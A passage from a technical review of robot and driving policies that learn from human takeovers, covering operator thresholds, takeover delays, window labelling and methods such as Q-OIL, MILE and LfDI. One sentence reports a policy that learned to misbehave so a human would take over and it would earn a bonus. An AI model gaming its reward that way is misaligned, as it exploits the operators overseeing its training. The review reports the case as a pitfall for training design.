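The filter classified 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases correctly, and 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres. But Zhou and colleagues created these cases by sampling moments of normal driving and assuming that a driver had taken over at each one. Real casual takeovers may cluster in busier scenes, where unusual movements are more common. The filter also discarded 94.7% of 600 simulated takeovers in which the perception system had failed to detect rubbish on the road. Discarding them makes sense if perception is a separate module, but in a policy that maps camera images straight to steering commands, the same error would be a failure of the policy itself.

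To test the training, the researchers recreated two kinds of real robotaxi takeover in a simulator, with 100 cases of each. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and in the other, an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases. The table gives results in percent. Runs that neither passed nor collided ended with the car stuck.

| Training | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
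|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRARL | 82 | 0 | 81 | 6 |
| Replaying the recordings unchanged | 55 | 45 | 58 | 42 |
| DRARL with a random start for the reason | 49 | 12 | 50 | 35 |

The gains are large, and the last row suggests that finding the right moment matters as well as adding variety. But every takeover in this comparison had a known cause in traffic, so the results don't measure the benefit of discarding casual takeovers. Measuring that would require training the same policy on a mixed set of takeovers, with and without the filter. The tests also used a separate policy trained in the simulator, not the robotaxi software whose behaviour had led to the original takeovers.

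The filter's definition of a reason is also narrow. A policy that has always followed other cars too closely will do so even in familiar traffic. If a driver takes over because of this, DRARL finds no unfamiliar movement and discards the takeover as casual. Zhou and colleagues report how often the filter recognises takeovers that it should discard, but not how often it discards real failures. Fleets would need the second figure before relying on the filter, because the policy won't learn to avoid real failures that the filter discards.

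## What makes people take over, and how much do their thresholds differ?

Even a takeover that responds to the robot's behaviour depends on how much the operator will tolerate. Simulated operators, such as those in the tests of RLIF and RIFT, usually take over when the robot's action is worse than the best one by more than a fixed threshold.

Suppose a loose grip on a carton is worth 0.3 less than a firm one. An operator whose threshold for taking over is a shortfall of 0.2 steps in, and a training method marks the grip as bad. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 lets the robot carry on, and the same grip counts as acceptable. Both operators have applied their own standard correctly. Someone who knew their thresholds could infer from the takeover that the shortfall was above 0.2, and from the second operator's decision not to step in that it was at most 0.5, but the log doesn't record the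 thresholds.

The fixed-threshold model also assumes that people react to single actions, and experiments with human operators cast doubt on this.

### Reacting to lost progress

In *Q-OIL*, eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function, V\*, to score the situations the robot reached.

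When people took over, the value of the robot's action relative to the best action was nearly the same as at other moments, which suggests they were not reacting to single poor actions. Over the preceding steps, however, the value of the robot's situation had typically levelled off or fallen. Every participant's takeovers followed lower progress than was seen elsewhere. The instructions may have encouraged this pattern, since the protocol describes participants as stepping in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress.

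The researchers turned the finding into a simple model of when people intervene:

P(intervention at time t) = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

In the best fit, the threshold δ on the change in value over the last k = 9 steps was −0.158. The intervention probability was 0.60 below the threshold and 0.38 above it. Because δ is negative, a robot that stands still doesn't cross the threshold; its value has to fall by more than 0.158. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.99, a drop of about that size, from 0.80 to 0.64, means going from about 22 steps away from success to about 44.

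The table shows how well three models predicted interventions in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Shortfall of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the average human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

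Recent progress predicts interventions better, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen. The model therefore leaves out much of what makes a person take over at a particular moment.

The choice of operator model still affects which training method looks best. In a test of six methods on two simulated tasks, simulated operators who followed the progress model produced the same ranking by final success as four human supervisors. Results from those who reacted to single actions favoured HG-DAgger, which did less well with people. The test was small, but it is a reason to be careful with results from simulated operators who have a fixed threshold.

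The appendices report the main findings for each participant, but the researchers fitted a single k and a single δ to everyone. The study therefore identifies a pattern that eight people shared but doesn't measure how much their thresholds differed.

### Why Q-OIL rewards corrections

The participants' corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions. After a human action during a takeover, the remaining route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as it would have been after the best action. For the human demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than when the person stepped in. These scores somewhat understate the quality of the corrections, since a person may have been following a different workable plan, such as grasping the object from the other side.

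Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. It adds a small bonus, b, to the reward for each step under human control, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. RLIF instead penalises the robot's last step before the takeover, to discourage whatever led to it. The two rules don't contradict each other because they score different actions. Q-OIL can leave the steps before a takeover unpenalised because it also has a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't have to use takeovers as a sign of failure.

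A bonus for human control can backfire, as it did when Peng and colleagues' policy learned to misbehave so that the human would take over. Q-OIL avoids this by training two value functions towards these targets:

Q_task(s, a): r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a): r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, and b is 0.025 on human steps and zero on all others. The policy favours actions with a high Q_opt. Both targets use Q_task to estimate future reward, and Q_task doesn't include the bonus, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps.

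In the shelf episode, with a single value function and a discount of 0.99, the bonuses for the operator's 60 steps would add up to about 1.13 at the start of the takeover. The bad grip 40 steps earlier would receive about 0.76 from them, a large amount when success is worth 1. With two functions, each human step gets 0.025 and the bad grip gets nothing. In simulation, performance with a single function fell as the researchers raised the bonus, but with two functions it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

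With Q-OIL, a physical two-armed robot also learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, succeeding in 50% of 30 trials, while the best competing method never completed the task. The bonus fades without anyone having to adjust it, because human steps make up less of the data as takeovers become rare. But Q-OIL mostly avoids the problem of differing thresholds. It uses a takeover as a source of actions to try, without estimating how bad the robot's behaviour had been.

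### Which movements prompt a correction

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, looked for the features of a robot's motion that lead people to step in. In their data, 120 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

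The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when the first correction would come. Its inputs were seven measurements taken throughout the motion:

- how closely the arm's direction matched that of a smooth, efficient path
- how far the arm was from its expected next position on that path
- how directly it was heading for the correct hole
- how steady its direction was from one step to the next
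- how easily an observer could tell where it was going
- its distance from the correct hole
- how much each step lengthened the total route

The last measurement represents the usual assumption that people respond only to inefficiency. A network given all seven measurements predicted corrections better than one given only the last, especially when the data included corrections near the end of the motion.

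The researchers then removed one measurement at a time. Leaving out the lengthening of the route made predictions worse in most comparisons. Leaving out directness made them worse when the data only included corrections made up to 80% or 90% of the way through the motion, and leaving out steadiness made them worse only when the data included the very last corrections. No single removal made predictions drastically worse, and removing the distance from the hole improved them.

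That last result is consistent with the finding about progress. A robot can be far from its goal and still be approaching it well, so distance alone is a weak sign of whether anything is wrong. The increase in route length is closer to a measure of lost progress, because it grows when the arm moves without getting nearer to finishing.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that people respond to the history of a motion as well as its current state, which agrees with *Q-OIL*. Their study provides less evidence about individual operators. The network's inputs did not identify who was watching or include that person's attention, tiredness or learned expectations of the robot. The researchers also divided the data by attempt, so the same person's corrections could appear in both the training and test data.

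### Different people watching the same robot

Measuring directly how thresholds vary requires several people to watch the same behaviour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 people and four recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Each recording included a point where the robot got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could step in once per recording by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, and doing so ended the run.

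The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experienced operators. Novices tended to react to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. One experienced operator thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have helped.

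After allowing for differences between the recordings, experience explained only about a tenth of the remaining variation in when people intervened. The published analysis implies that, among people with similar experience watching the same recording, the time of intervention had a standard deviation of a little under two minutes. Some of that spread may be individual inconsistency, which can't be separated out because nobody saw the same recording twice. The spread is still far larger than the one- or two-second windows that methods such as Sirius label as bad. However, the robot explored slowly, so the spread would probably be smaller for a robot arm about to drop something.

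Jiang and colleagues also simulated what happened after each intervention. Robots helped by novices did not cover significantly more area than a robot left alone, while those helped by the other two groups did better. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help. Many of the early interventions may therefore have been precautionary. However, novices also placed their waypoints less well, which would make even a necessary intervention look useless. The experienced group was small, and the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

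Operators of robot arms vary too. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), three people with different amounts of experience each trained an arm to hang a mug on a rack. In the first round of 25 attempts, they were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the gap was smaller, with shares of 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. These figures reflect skill as well as the threshold for taking over, because someone who needs longer to fix a problem also spends more time in control.

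### Operators who are too strict, too lax or inconsistent

An operator's threshold also affects how useful their data is for training. Spencer and colleagues tested this by simulating a small car and an operator whose threshold they could set exactly. They tried five thresholds on a cost scale from −1 to 1 and compared the resulting policies after 200 steps of training with EIL.

A moderate threshold for taking over worked best. A very strict operator took over so early that the car rarely got into the situations it needed to learn about, and the operator did more of the driving. If the operator never lets go, the method becomes behavioural cloning. A very lax operator hardly ever took over, so the car received few corrections and few signs that anything was wrong.

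The best threshold probably depends on the robot and the task, so fleets can't adopt one from this test. But the test shows that asking operators to step in at the slightest doubt can slow learning. That instruction may still be right where mistakes are dangerous.

An operator may also apply different standards to similar situations. Spencer and colleagues studied this in a car-racing game, with a trained neural network as the operator. The network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so its takeovers mislabeled some good and some bad situations. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then plateaued at limited performance.

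With such conflicting labels, the trained policy also depends heavily on its starting parameters. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect. That is plausible, but the network may also have driven imperfectly, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of poor driving and inconsistent takeovers.

### Do thresholds change as trust grows?

One person's threshold can also change over time. People who see a robot succeed are usually expected to come to trust it and tolerate more before stepping in. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies this idea to a robot that clears a table with a person's help. People who distrust the robot are likely to move a wine glass themselves, because the consequences of a failure would be serious.

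If growing trust raises an operator's threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, the loose grip with a shortfall of 0.3 leads to a takeover at first but not later. The takeover rate falls even though the robot hasn't improved. Testing the policy separately can rule this out. In Ai and colleagues' main experiments, the average takeover time per attempt fell by 72% over four rounds while success without supervision rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, so most of that fall must reflect a better policy.

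Evidence from people complicates the simple account of trust. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same shape-placing task with 60 people. Half supervised a robot whose planned motion would succeed in 75% of attempts, and half supervised one that would succeed in 25%. The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the less competent one.

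People corrected the competent robot earlier. When the robot moved efficiently towards its target, the first correction came after 13.5 seconds on average for the competent robot and 14.3 seconds for the other. The difference was similar when the robot exaggerated its motion to make its target obvious. The proposed explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign that it may disappoint them, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

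The study also reports how often people made the wrong decision:

| Published measure | Competent robot | Less competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |

The first row suggests that people missed more failures by the less competent robot, again the reverse of what the researchers expected. But the table doesn't fit the experiment's design. By design, 48 of the less competent robot's 64 attempts would fail without correction and 16 would succeed. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, about 5 of some 21 uncorrected attempts would be failures, or 26%, but the table gives 4.1%.

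The numbers do fit closely if the first and third rows are swapped. People then missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the other robot's, as the trust hypothesis predicts. The finding about missed failures is therefore unreliable as published. The result on timing doesn't depend on these rates, but its statistical significance is probably overstated because the analysis treated each person's corrections as independent.

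Comparing two groups also doesn't show how one person changes. Wang and colleagues split each session in half and found that people missed more corrections in the first half than in the second. They seem to have become better at spotting failures over a session of about an hour, with no sign of growing complacency. An operator who watches the same fleet for months may behave differently.

Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study suggests that familiarity with a robot can raise the threshold for taking over, because people who knew that the robot could often free itself waited for it to do so. In the shape-placing task, a robot heading for the wrong hole never corrected itself, so people had no reason to wait. Learning about a robot may therefore raise or lower an operator's threshold, depending on whether the robot tends to recover from its mistakes.

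### Modelling the operator's decision

*MILE*, the method that treats an uncorrected stretch as evidence of only a small difference between the operator's action and the robot's, offers a partial repair. Instead of assuming a sharp threshold, Korkmaz and Bıyık model the probability of a takeover:

P(takeover | s, a_H) = Φ(Q(s, a_H) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a_H is the action the operator would take, and the expectation is over the actions a′ that the operator thinks the robot might take. The constant c represents the effort of intervening. The formula is a probit model because Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

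Suppose the operator expects a shortfall of 0.3, and the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of a takeover is then about 84% if c is 0.2 and about 2% if c is 0.5. The constant c therefore acts as the threshold, but a takeover or its absence is now evidence about the shortfall rather than proof that it was above or below c.

The model includes the operator's beliefs because people usually have to decide before they see what the robot will do. If a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the operator takes over because they expect it to knock the jar off. They would be less alarmed if the jar were plastic, since the loss would be smaller. The model can also treat trust as a belief about what the robot will do, because someone who expects the robot to stop in time sees less reason to intervene.

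The true values Q are unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. Differences in value then equal differences in the logarithms of the operator's action probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_H(a | s) − ln π_H(a′ | s)

This removes the need for a reward function. The method trains one neural network for the robot's new policy, which stands in for π_H, and another for the operator's mental model of the robot. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks together predict when the operator intervened, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the operator's actions. Uncorrected steps can therefore improve the policy without requiring it to copy the robot's actions. After training, engineers discard the mental model.

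In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative after one round of training, using 15 attempts in the three robot-arm tasks and 5 in a lunar-lander task. A study with ten people and a real arm tested the model of takeovers. The participants intervened 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention and an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

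That is evidence that the model's structure helps, but it doesn't address differences between operators. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c separately for each task but used the same value for every operator. On the real arm, c was 70 and the standard deviation was 100, on the scale of the log probabilities. Even if an operator expected the robot to do exactly as well as they would, the model would give a takeover probability of about 24% at each step. An unusually patient operator would take over less often, and training could wrongly count that patience as approval of the robot's actions.

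The obvious extension is to estimate c for each operator, but takeovers alone may not be enough. An operator who expects a shortfall of 0.3 and has a c of 0.5 is exactly as likely to take over as one who expects no shortfall and has a c of 0.2. The first operator tolerates bad behaviour, while the second is stricter but doesn't anticipate it. Engineers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the operators' predictions of what the robot will do next.

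The model also assumes that the operator's beliefs about the robot are accurate and that the decision to take over depends only on the current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limits and note that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before they step in. Recent history helped predict interventions in both *Q-OIL* and the correction-timing study, which suggests that the second limit matters. A fuller model would combine a memory of recent progress with a separate threshold for each operator, and would need enough data from each person to fit both.

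## What happens to the labels when a takeover comes late?

Once the robot's behaviour crosses an operator's threshold for stepping in, the operator still needs time to take over. In the shelf episode, the log records the takeover at 24.0 seconds but not the bad grip at 20.0, so which steps a training method labels as bad depends on a guess about the length of the delay.

### Where the delay comes from

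If the operator were supervising the shelf robot from another building, the four seconds might break down like this:

| Part of the delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The picture travels to the operator's screen | 0.2 |
| The operator notices the slipping carton | 1.3 |
| The operator waits to see whether it settles | 1.5 |
| The operator decides to take over | 0.5 |
| The operator reaches for the controls | 0.4 |
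| The command travels to the robot | 0.1 |

Network lag is usually one of the smaller parts of the delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures from US driverless-vehicle companies in 2026. The companies' average one-way lag ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst case was 500 milliseconds. Their remote staff mostly advise the vehicles rather than drive them. For remote driving, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a total lag of 162 to 178 milliseconds on live networks. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured a lag of about 413 milliseconds in a remote-driving simulator before they added any network delay.

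At 10 decisions per second, half a second of lag shifts the labels by only five steps. Engineers can also correct for the lag, because the software can record which video frame was on the operator's screen when they took over.

The human parts of the delay are longer and vary more. Most measurements come from experiments in which a car signals its driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large analysis that they review, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was shorter, at 1.14 seconds, with manufacturers' averages between 0.83 and 3.10. In one simulator study, young drivers took 2.58 seconds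 in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Individual times are also skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than the average.

These figures mostly leave out the time needed to notice a problem, because a takeover request alerts the driver to it. Operators in human-gated systems often get no such request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore times drivers' actions relative to the logged disengagement, so its timings don't show when the problem began.

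*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments on silent failures, in which the automation fails without an alert. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often in one experiment, and drivers in another braked later than they did when driving manually. An alert doesn't always help, either. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane.

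Distraction can add more time than all the other parts of the delay combined. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes a study of people supervising a self-driving 40-tonne truck from a remote workstation. On average, a reading task slowed their decisions by 4.2 seconds and their reactions by 5.3 seconds, which is 53 steps for the shelf robot.

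People who aren't supervising at all can take much longer. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of untrained users, people took an average of 18.81 seconds to react to a robot's error. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so a few reactions must have come very late. Trained operators should react faster, but these times suggest how long an error can go without a response.

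Some delay is deliberate. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. The researchers had set a failure point in each recording in advance, and novices tended to act before it, so the delay can also be negative. If an operator takes over before the robot has failed, the window before the takeover may contain no failure.

### Choosing the length of the window

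A pre-intervention window replaces all these unknown times with a single number. The table shows which steps in the shelf episode each window length would label as bad.

| Window | Sound steps before the grip | Steps of the bad grip | Steps of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3.5 s | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 s | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 s | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 10 s | 60 | 5 | 35 |

The 1.5-second window misses the mistake, as it did for Sirius and EIL, so the bad grip counts as acceptable. The 5-second window includes the mistake, but it also marks as bad a full second of correct restocking before it and every step after it. Only 5 of the 50 steps it marks as bad are part of the mistake.

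Not every step after a mistake should be labeled bad. Some steps make things worse, such as lifting the slipping carton higher. Others would have been correct if the mistake hadn't happened. In one example from *Signal or 'Noise'*, a robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, made the motions of loading it anyway, closed the machine and brewed plain water. Closing the machine would have been correct with a capsule inside. Given enough examples, a policy can learn that closing the machine is bad only when it's empty. With few examples, it may learn to avoid closing the machine at all.

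The 4-second window fits the shelf episode exactly only because the delay is known. Suppose that half of an operator's takeovers come within 2 seconds of the mistake and one in ten comes after more than 6 seconds. A 2-second window then misses the start of the mistake in half of the cases. A 6-second window includes the start in nine cases out of ten, but in half of all cases it also labels as failures at least 40 steps that came before the mistake.

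RLIF doesn't use a window, but a delay still makes it harder to tell which action caused a takeover. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed simulated takeovers by a fixed number of steps, RLIF's performance got worse, while RIFT continued to perform well.

Another option is to leave the doubtful steps unlabelled. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps on data in which many takeovers came late. EIL did poorly when they labelled all 30 steps as bad or everything outside the window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps were of mixed quality, and labelled only earlier steps as good. In the shelf episode, if a gap of 4 seconds or more were left unlabelled, EIL wouldn't learn that the bad grip was acceptable, but it wouldn't learn that the grip was bad either.

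### How early the warning signs appear

Driving data provides some evidence on how far back a window would have to reach. For the 285 safety-critical takeovers in ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues gave a vision-language model still frames from 5, 3 and 1 seconds before the driver's first action, along with speeds and distances. They asked it to look for early signs of the hazard. The model found usable cues at least 3 seconds ahead in 59.3% of the cases. In 57.2%, the cues were already visible in the earliest frame, so many of them may have appeared earlier.

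The share was highest for traffic hazards, at 63.7%, where brake lights often give warning. It was 47.4% for problems such as faded lane markings and roadworks, and 37.5% for conditions such as glare, darkness and wet roads.

In most of these critical cases, a window of 1.5 or 2 seconds would begin after the hazard had become visible. If the car should have started braking 4 seconds before the takeover, its failure to brake would count as acceptable for at least the first 2 seconds.

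But the finding doesn't justify a 5-second window for every takeover. A cue marks a moment when the car could have reacted, which may be well before it needed to. In the other 40.7% of cases, the model found no cue 3 seconds ahead, so a 5-second window would probably include some sound driving. The 59.3% may also be too high, because the researchers asked the model to find early cues in clips they had already identified as critical. They checked its answers for consistency with each other but did not compare them with human judgements.

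A single window length therefore fits poorly even within one dataset. The recording could help set the start of each window, as it does in DRARL for hazards caused by other road users.

### What late corrections teach

Delay also affects methods that copy only the operator's steps. Zhu, Meger and Dudek give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over only when the robot is about to crash, it learns how to avoid a tree it has almost reached but gets no example of how to correct the drift while it is still small.

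In the shelf episode, HG-DAgger learns from 60 operator steps, which begin after the carton has been slipping for 3.5 seconds. A takeover at 21.0 seconds would have shown the robot how to respond when the carton had only just begun to slip. Because the operator took over later, the 35 steps of slipping have no human action attached. The retrained policy may let the next carton slip just as far before reaching a situation it has learned to handle. If the operator steps in late again, the new data will have the same gap.

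Late takeovers could also have a benefit, since they show the robot how to recover from serious trouble. To see which effect is larger, Zhu and colleagues varied the delay in a simulation of a humanoid robot. The figure is too difficult for a person to control, so a trained expert policy played the operator. It took over when the robot's recent errors added up to more than a threshold α:

Σ c\*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α

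The sum runs over the last w steps, and c\* is the cost that the operator privately assigns to each action, which in this test was the squared difference between the robot's action and the expert's. A single very bad action can cross the threshold immediately, while small errors take time to accumulate. *Q-OIL* provides evidence that people respond to recent history, and this trigger fits that evidence better than one based on single actions.

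If each step of the bad grip and the slipping has a penalty of 0.1, an operator with an α of 1 takes over at 21.1 seconds, and one with an α of 3.9 takes over at 24.0 seconds if w is at least 40 steps.

HG-DAgger's policy earned a reward of 4,165 when it trained on low-delay takeovers, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a high delay. The datasets were the same size, so the drop of about 20% from low to high delay came from the kind of corrections in them. The benefit of having data from serious trouble didn't make up for the missing early corrections.

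However, the experiment does not distinguish lateness from tolerance. A strict operator who looks away and an attentive one who tolerates large errors can both have a high α, but they produce different data. The tolerant operator never corrects small errors that stop growing, while the distracted one may correct them if they happen while he or she is watching. The simulated expert never looked away, so its high-delay data is more like the tolerant operator's.

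### Asking operators how late they were

The same paper proposes a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), which uses the operators' own assessment of each delay. People are poor at giving exact numbers, so Zhu and colleagues use a scale with four levels:

1. The robot has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It has made a significant mistake. For example, it will crash within 10 steps unless someone intervenes.
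3. It is in a critical state, and only an immediate takeover can save the run.
4. It has already crashed, or the operator has taken over but can't prevent the run from failing.

Operators can give these ratings after each takeover or after all the data is collected. The scale measures how far the trouble had progressed, and time only indirectly. LfDI treats the rating as the operator's threshold α at that moment.

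LfDI then compares segments of w steps. A segment that ended in a takeover must have had a cost above its threshold, and a segment without a takeover must have had a cost no higher than its own threshold. If the first threshold is at least as high as the second, the first segment must have had the higher cost. For example, a segment that led to a level 3 takeover had a higher cost than a segment without a takeover under a level 2 operator. But LfDI learns nothing from comparing a level 1 takeover with a segment without a takeover under a level 4 operator, because that operator would have tolerated a high cost and either segment could have the higher one.

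From the valid comparisons, LfDI trains a neural network to estimate the cost c(s, a) of each step. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total estimated costs of two segments, the model gives the probability that segment i is the costlier one as

P = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

Training minimises −ln P for each pair in which segment i ended in the takeover. With totals of 3 and 1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

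A step isn't labeled bad just because it is close to a takeover. Bad grips get a high penalty if they are common in segments that end in takeovers and rare in segments that don't, while careful handling that appears equally often in both gets a low one.

The comparisons alone leave the scale of the costs undetermined. Adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally and leaves P unchanged. LfDI therefore has a second loss that anchors the costs. It adds random noise ε to the operator's action a\* and trains the network to give the result a cost equal to the size of the noise:

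(c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

An undisturbed human action then has a cost of about zero. Finally, LfDI trains the policy to copy the operator's actions where they exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. This gives the policy some guidance for the 35 steps of slipping, which HG-DAgger ignores.

LfDI also uses runs that nobody supervised. If such a run ends in a crash, the software rates it as level 4. These runs take no operator time, but the software has to detect the failure itself, which is easy for a collision in a simulator and harder for a carton placed upside down on a shelf.

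Engineers still have to choose w. If they set it to 30, as in the paper's example, the segment before the shelf takeover would start at 21.0 seconds, after the bad grip. LfDI could then learn the cost of such grips only from other episodes in which the operator stepped in sooner.

### Results in simulated driving

In one study, human operators supervised a simulated car in three driving tasks. To imitate the effect of growing trust, the researchers asked them to tolerate more as the policy improved. The operators also took over late without being asked to, sometimes because they didn't react in time and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

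The table shows the termination rate, which is the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On the highway, LfDI's car also travelled 928 units of distance, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger and 130 for EIL. The gains in the other tasks were smaller. LfDI completed the roundabout in 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At the intersection, their completion rates were nearly equal, at 51% and 52%, perhaps because other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road. The highway task had the most takeovers, over 2,200, so LfDI had more data to learn from.

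Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's failure to its assumption that steps without a takeover are good, which made its cost function too optimistic when takeovers came late. That is plausible, but EIL may also have failed because its cost function lacked an anchor. LfDI uses a second loss as an anchor, and without that loss its termination rate on the highway rose to 0.99. The description of the EIL baseline doesn't mention anything similar.

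LfDI also had information that the other methods lacked. Without the unsupervised runs, its termination rate was 0.50, still well below HG-DAgger's. Another baseline learned costs from direct human comparisons of recorded segments, with at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers. That baseline's termination rate was 0.83, so extra human judgements alone don't explain LfDI's gain.

In the humanoid test, LfDI scored 3,863 on the high-delay data, compared with 3,343 for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with low-delay takeovers, so on this task, prompt takeovers helped more than using a method that allowed for late ones.

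### Can operators judge their own delays?

LfDI depends on operators rating honestly and reasonably accurately. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the operators' ratings with the tolerance level they had asked for, the highway termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Poor ratings therefore removed about half of the method's advantage over HG-DAgger. The comparison rule also needs a threshold for quiet segments, but operators rate only their takeovers.

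People may not judge their own takeovers well. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) tested 40 drivers in a simulator whose automation switched itself off with a warning. After taking over, 69% unintentionally left their lane, but all except one described the takeover as successful. Among those who first accelerated and steered, 32% later remembered braking. These drivers were judging their control of the car, not their delay, but an operator who misremembers which pedal they pressed may also misjudge how far a problem had progressed.

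Operators could rate their takeovers while watching the recording, so they would rely less on memory. The rewinding procedure in *Meituan-Robotics-0* goes further by giving each takeover its own window, but the operator has to stop the robot and search the recording every time.

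## What does silence mean when nobody was watching?

A late takeover at least leaves an entry in the log. If nobody notices a failure, the log records no intervention, so most training methods count the robot's behaviour as acceptable.

In the last 30 seconds of the shelf episode, the robot runs without a takeover. The operator may have watched closely and been satisfied, had the video on screen without paying attention, or been busy with another robot. The log looks the same in all three cases, but only close watching gives good evidence that the robot was doing well.

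The value of that evidence depends on e, the chance that the operator would have taken over if the robot had failed. Let f be the share of all stretches that contain a failure. The chance that a stretch without a takeover contained one is then

f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) uses this formula in a general method for learning from incomplete labels. The table applies the formula to a robot that fails in 5% of stretches, with invented values of e.

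| What the operator was doing | e | Chance that a stretch without a takeover was a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Watching closely | 95% | 0.3% |
| Watching inattentively | 50% | 2.6% |
| Not watching | 0% | 5.0% |

When nobody is watching, the absence of a takeover leaves the chance of a failure exactly where it was.

### One operator, twenty robots

Woowa Brothers runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin and has about 20 delivery robots in Seoul. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports the company's announcement that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots. When the service started in February 2025, an operator had to watch two or three robots on screen continuously. 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, reports that the number of robots per operator had reached at least ten by April 2026.

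An operator who divided an hour evenly among 20 robots would watch each for three minutes. Woowa Brothers no longer requires even that much watching, because its monitoring system gives operators a task only when a robot needs help.

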